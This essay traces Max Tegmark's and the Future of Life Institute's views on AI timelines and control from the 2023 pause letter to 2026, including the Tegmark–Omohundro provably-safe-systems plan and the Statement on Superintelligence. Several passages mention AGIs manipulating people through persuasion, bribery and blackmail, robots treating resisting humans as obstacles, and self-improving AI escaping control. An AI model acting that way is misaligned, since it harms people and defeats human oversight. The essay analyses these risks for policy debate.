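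The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* makes this objection in political terms, arguing that governments link AI to survival and military advantage and so will hold back only if they trust each other. FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. Asilomar shows that researchers can restrain themselves, but those biologists were not in a race between the world's largest companies and armies. Tegmark conceded part of the point when he wrote that "No player can pause alone."

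*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* raises the possibility that safety research would stall too, because researchers would have no new systems to test their ideas on and mistaken theories would go uncorrected. This is close to Hanson's point about concrete designs. It is a serious objection to a pause of many years but a weaker one to a pause of six months, since researchers would still have had GPT-4, which they were far from understanding.

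Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought FLI's letter asked for too little and refused to sign it. On 29 March he argued in TIME for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He believed that the safety problems might take several decades to solve, which was also Tegmark's guess in 2017. If so, a six-month pause would make almost no difference. FLI never claimed otherwise, and its best defence is that a short pause might have made a longer one possible. In April, Tegmark linked to the essay as a rare case of the mainstream press discussing superintelligence openly.

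### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. When Tegmark's essay appeared, neither Altman nor Hassabis had agreed to the request. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he didn't present this as compliance. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and it later reported that Gemini had beaten GPT-4 on most tests. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

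In April the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking In The Pause*, a policy brief with recommendations for governments that applied regardless of whether "the labs will heed our call". Within months of the letter, the heads of several leading laboratories signed a public statement that AI could drive humanity extinct, while their companies kept training larger models.

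## From a pause to a ban: Tegmark's position and the state of AI, late 2023 to 2026

In April 2023 Tegmark wrote that nobody had a trustworthy plan for controlling superintelligence. Five months later he published a proposal with Steve Omohundro, the AI researcher who had argued that machines would protect their goals. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that people should run a powerful AI system only if it came with a mathematical proof that it obeyed rules people had written. AI would do most of the building, so the safety research might take much less than decades.

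### Programs that carry their own proofs

AI companies mostly try to make a model safe by training it further until its behaviour fits human preferences. Tegmark and Omohundro thought this useful but inadequate against anyone who wants the model to do harm. Testing can find faults, but it takes a proof to show that there are none left, and then only within what the proof covers. Even a superintelligence can't prove something false, so people could accept its proof without trusting the machine that wrote it.

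Their main tool was proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. This is software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what the software must and must not do. Producing it requires discovering a method for the task, writing the specification and the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Neural networks were already better than people at discovering methods for tasks such as translation, but they store what they learn in a form nobody can read. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted AI to extract those methods, rewrite them as ordinary code and prove the code correct. People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them notice what they had left out.

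The plan depends on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length. If each symbol has two possible values, a proof of 40 symbols is one of about a trillion candidates. Splitting the proof into two independent halves of 20 symbols leaves about two million candidates to search. Checking a proof only means going through it step by step, and one existing checker is about 300 lines long. People would have to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof.

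The two men also wanted chips that would not run code without a suitable proof, and similar locks on drones and DNA synthesis machines. Otherwise a terrorist could run an unproved system. The plan would therefore require every maker of powerful hardware to follow a global standard.

Tegmark and Omohundro cited Metaculus forecasts that put AGI in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, with superintelligence a few years later. A method that took decades would therefore be too late. They answered the objection that automating all this might take that long by pointing out that most researchers had recently thought GPT-4's abilities were decades away too. GPT-4's early arrival is a good reason not to rule out a breakthrough, but it doesn't show that one will come in time. They also conceded that an AI might need to be at AGI level before it could turn its own knowledge into readable code,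 which some researchers would consider too late. Their alternative was to have another AI examine the network from outside.

Tegmark and Omohundro had better evidence that AI could learn to find proofs. In 2020 an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of the theorems in Metamath, a library of computer-checked mathematics, and in 2022 a Meta system proved 82.6%. The two men suspected that automated proof was where several other parts of AI had been around 2014, just before machine learning transformed them.

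But people had already stated all those theorems exactly, and nobody has an equally exact statement of "don't harm humans". In the terms of *Life 3.0*, the proposal could largely solve verification, but it helps much less with validation, because people still have to choose the right requirements.

Tegmark and Omohundro replied that provable safety could bring large benefits before anyone solved this, starting with things that are easy to specify, such as a rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Such a rule would stop many attacks, but not an AI that talked an employee into giving up a password, because the AI would then have valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expected AGIs to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery and blackmail.

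A proof about the physical world also depends on a model of that world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), written before the proposal, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a safety proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Somebody might also feed a camera false images or alter a chip in the factory, and Tegmark and Omohundro listed both among the problems still to solve.

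They called their approach the only path to controllable AGI. They argued from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be some way to violate it. That is fair for a fully described machine with finitely many states. But a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, so a system with no known proof may still be safe, and the argument is a strong reason to want proofs but a weaker reason to rely on them alone.

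### Aguirre drops "decades"

In March 2025 Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded FLI with Tegmark and was its executive director, rejected the old timeline in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre (2025) wrote that the idea of AGI being decades away was "simply no longer tenable" to the vast majority of experts. He cited the money going into AI, the steady gains from more computing power, the private expectations of company leaders, and forecasters who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within two to five years.

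Aguirre was writing about AGI, whereas the 2017 passage was about machines far beyond human level. Under his demanding definition, an AGI had to match or exceed top human ability while acting independently across a wide range of tasks. But he acknowledged that the forecasters and companies he cited used their own definitions.

Aguirre's "vast majority" was probably too strong in 2025. The combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047, and Fortune (2025) reported in the same month as Aguirre's essay that many researchers saw the companies' claims about imminent AGI as marketing spin. Fortune's report shows that experts were less united than Aguirre suggested, but not that most still said "decades", since a researcher could dismiss those claims as spin and still expect AGI in fifteen years.

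By 2026 even some people who argued against very short timelines no longer thought advanced AI was decades away. In an interview with Wiblin that year, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median estimate for AI able to take over the world or at least double the rate of scientific progress. He stressed that his uncertainty was wide and that he couldn't rule out such a system within nine months. Twelve years is long by the AI companies' standards, but much shorter than the 28 or 38 years implied by the Puerto Rico poll.

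In a June 2025 interview quoted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark said people were "much closer to figuring out how to build this stuff" than how to control it. He had feared this in 2017 and wanted researchers to start early on safety to prevent it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a much stronger demand than the pause letter. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supports building it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. FLI's web page on *Artificial Intelligence* showed 134,015 signatures by October 2026.

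The pause letter called for a pause of at least six months, regardless of what researchers achieved in that time. The prohibition has no fixed length and forbids building superintelligence until the safety research is finished. If everyone obeyed it, nobody would need to know how long superintelligence or the safety research would take, which fits Tegmark's earlier claim that experts can't predict when superintelligence will arrive. If the safety problems do take decades to solve, the prohibition should last for decades.

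The condition of scientific consensus may be very hard to meet. In 2017 Tegmark's main evidence about timelines was that leading experts disagreed, and they may disagree just as much about whether a superintelligence would be safe. The Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there was a consensus. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He is right that it is conditional, but it would work as a ban until the conditions were met.

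The Statement's prohibition also covers only superintelligence, while Aguirre wanted hard limits on computing power to stop AGI as well. If the step from AGI to superintelligence could be very quick, as Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0*, a government that waited for AGI before enforcing the prohibition might have almost no time to act.

FLI's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says leading experts believe superintelligence is "less than ten years away". It is now dated March 2026, although the launch was the previous October. In 2017 Tegmark had also reported what others thought, but their estimate then was "at least decades". FLI now defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than the one in Tegmark's book.

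Tegmark overstated public support when he said in the announcement that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". FLI's poll had found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development, but the other 95% would include anyone who wanted light regulation or had no opinion. A better figure from the same poll is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

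### Tegmark on timing since the Statement

A week after the launch, Tegmark discussed it on public radio, in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. He said that AI was still well below human level at certain tasks and that, depending on whom one asked, it would take "two, five or 10 years". He was "very humble about how long it's going to take", but said people had mostly stopped saying 50 or 100 years. The host had asked about superintelligence, but Tegmark had just been describing the tasks at which AI still trailed people, so his figures may refer to AGI rather than superintelligence.

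He was more confident that a prohibition was possible. His example was human cloning, which scientists and the public rejected even though it could have been very profitable. It shows that a profitable technology isn't inevitable, as he had argued since 2017. But the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because no large industry depended on cloning people, and a cloned person is easy to distinguish from permitted medical research. An AI company, by contrast, can approach superintelligence by improving products it already sells legally.

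In January 2026 Tegmark appeared with the historian Yuval Noah Harari at Davos and said that most of the serious technical people he knew had stopped talking about decades. FLI's newsletter describes the event in *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*.

In an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating that October, Tegmark described superintelligence as a new species because it could preserve its complexity and copy itself, according to a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей* (2026). *Life 3.0* defines life in almost the same way. Tegmark imagined robots that clear land, build factories and make more robots. If they decided to cover California with data centres and people resisted the demolition of their homes, the robots might treat the people as an obstacle, as people treat ants. He complained that those who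 expect humans to stay in charge never explain how they would control billions of faster and smarter machines. The report gives no estimate of when any of this might happen.

On 13 November FLI published a podcast episode with Tegmark, *What Rogue AI Bot Swarms Reveal About Losing Control (with Max Tegmark)*. His subject had not changed, but he now expected superintelligence sooner.

### Has superintelligence arrived?

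Superintelligence, which the book defines as general intelligence far beyond human level, had not arrived by December 2026. When Tegmark spoke to The World in October 2025, AI was already better than people at speaking 200 languages and extremely good at mathematics, but worse than people at other tasks. A system with such gaps is not yet an AGI in the book's sense, let alone a superintelligence.

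Tegmark thought machines might get from AGI to superintelligence by redesigning themselves. In 2026, Scientific American reported, the AI company Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems. The company also said that AI that improves itself without people was "not there yet", but might come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Writing code is only part of designing a better model, so the 80% figure doesn't measure Claude's share of the research.

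Tegmark's 2017 sentence was about what worried people expected, and their expectations have plainly changed, though nine years is too short to refute a forecast of "at least decades". In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views and that Anthropic's head of alignment had called Coxon correct. In 2017 Tegmark had listed as a myth the claim that worried people think superintelligence is only a few years away, and FLI's web page still listed it as one in 2026. Worried people at the leading laboratories now often do think so. However, Coxon wrote "could", so a person who gave it a 10% chance might agree with him and still have a median forecast in the 2030s.

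In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded to the alarm by denying that Anthropic and OpenAI were able to create superintelligent AI. This is narrower than Rodney Brooks's claim to be 100% sure, because it covers only two companies. Tegmark's answer to Brooks, that such confidence has a poor record, also applies to Newport's claim.

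### Are the safety problems solved?

Tegmark's guess that solving the safety problems might take decades has held up better than his guess that superintelligence was decades away. Yoshua Bengio, whom Hardin quotes from FLI's announcement of the Statement, said that scientists still had to work out how to design AI systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". He also thought that leading systems could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years, which would leave too little time for safety research that takes decades.

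Aguirre was more pessimistic. He argued that people could not control the kind of superhuman AI companies are pursuing, because they couldn't understand or predict it. He also thought many dangers would remain even if researchers made AI reliably do what people want, since a handful of companies could still use it to absorb much of the economy. If he is right, starting safety research earlier would not have been enough, and the case for a prohibition doesn't depend on how long that research takes. But Aguirre and Bengio both backed the prohibition, so a similar admission from inside an AI company carries more weight.

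In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model do what people intend, "often generalizes poorly". He wrote that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is close to a problem in *Life 3.0*, how to get a machine to adopt human goals. A model may behave well in the situations its developers trained it on but differently in others, and a superintelligence would meet many situations nobody had foreseen.

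These statements are good evidence that the problems are still unsolved nine years after the book, even though far more people now work on them. They don't show how much longer solving them will take. AI may speed up the work, as Tegmark and Omohundro hoped, but a laboratory that uses AI to speed up safety research can also use it to build stronger models faster.

### How much to slow down

None of the leading laboratories agreed to pause in 2023, but by 2026 many of their employees wanted some way to slow down. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signers could support having these tools without thinking it was time to use them.

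Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models, and Sam Altman said much the same later that day, according to FQxI's *Could AI Become Conscious?*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one, but opposed a general pause.

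The 90-day wait is aimed at the danger Tegmark described in chapter 7, where a machine improves itself so quickly that people have only days or hours to get its goals right. The wait would give them much more time, but it would do little for research that needs decades, because even eight such waits would add only about two years. Amodei's plan makes sense if people can test each new model and fix its problems within months. If making AI safe requires a scientific advance that nobody has made yet, FLI's open-ended prohibition fits better, though it is much harder to enforce.

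On 28 September FLI's director of policy, Mark Brakel, called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. That is a reasonable suspicion about a company whose smaller rivals might struggle to meet such rules. It applies less to FLI, which sells no AI models, and it doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

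Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan disagreed with both camps about what most needs attention. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accepted that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argued that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. A hospital or a court can take years to reorganise its work around a tool that already exists. They therefore wanted to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they considered the most neglected defence.

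Their argument is strongest for effects that depend on people choosing to use AI. Tegmark fears a system that takes control without anyone choosing to adopt it, so he could accept everything they say about hospitals and still want a ban. The disagreement is about how much a very intelligent machine could do without human cooperation. Ord took a position between them, suggesting that a superintelligence inside a data centre might at first lack the abilities needed to transform the economy.

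Yet Ord also supported a moratorium on superintelligence, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, though he thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He reasoned, much as Tegmark had in 2017, that governments should prepare for AI that comes early and also start on the treaties, institutions and technical work that may take many years.
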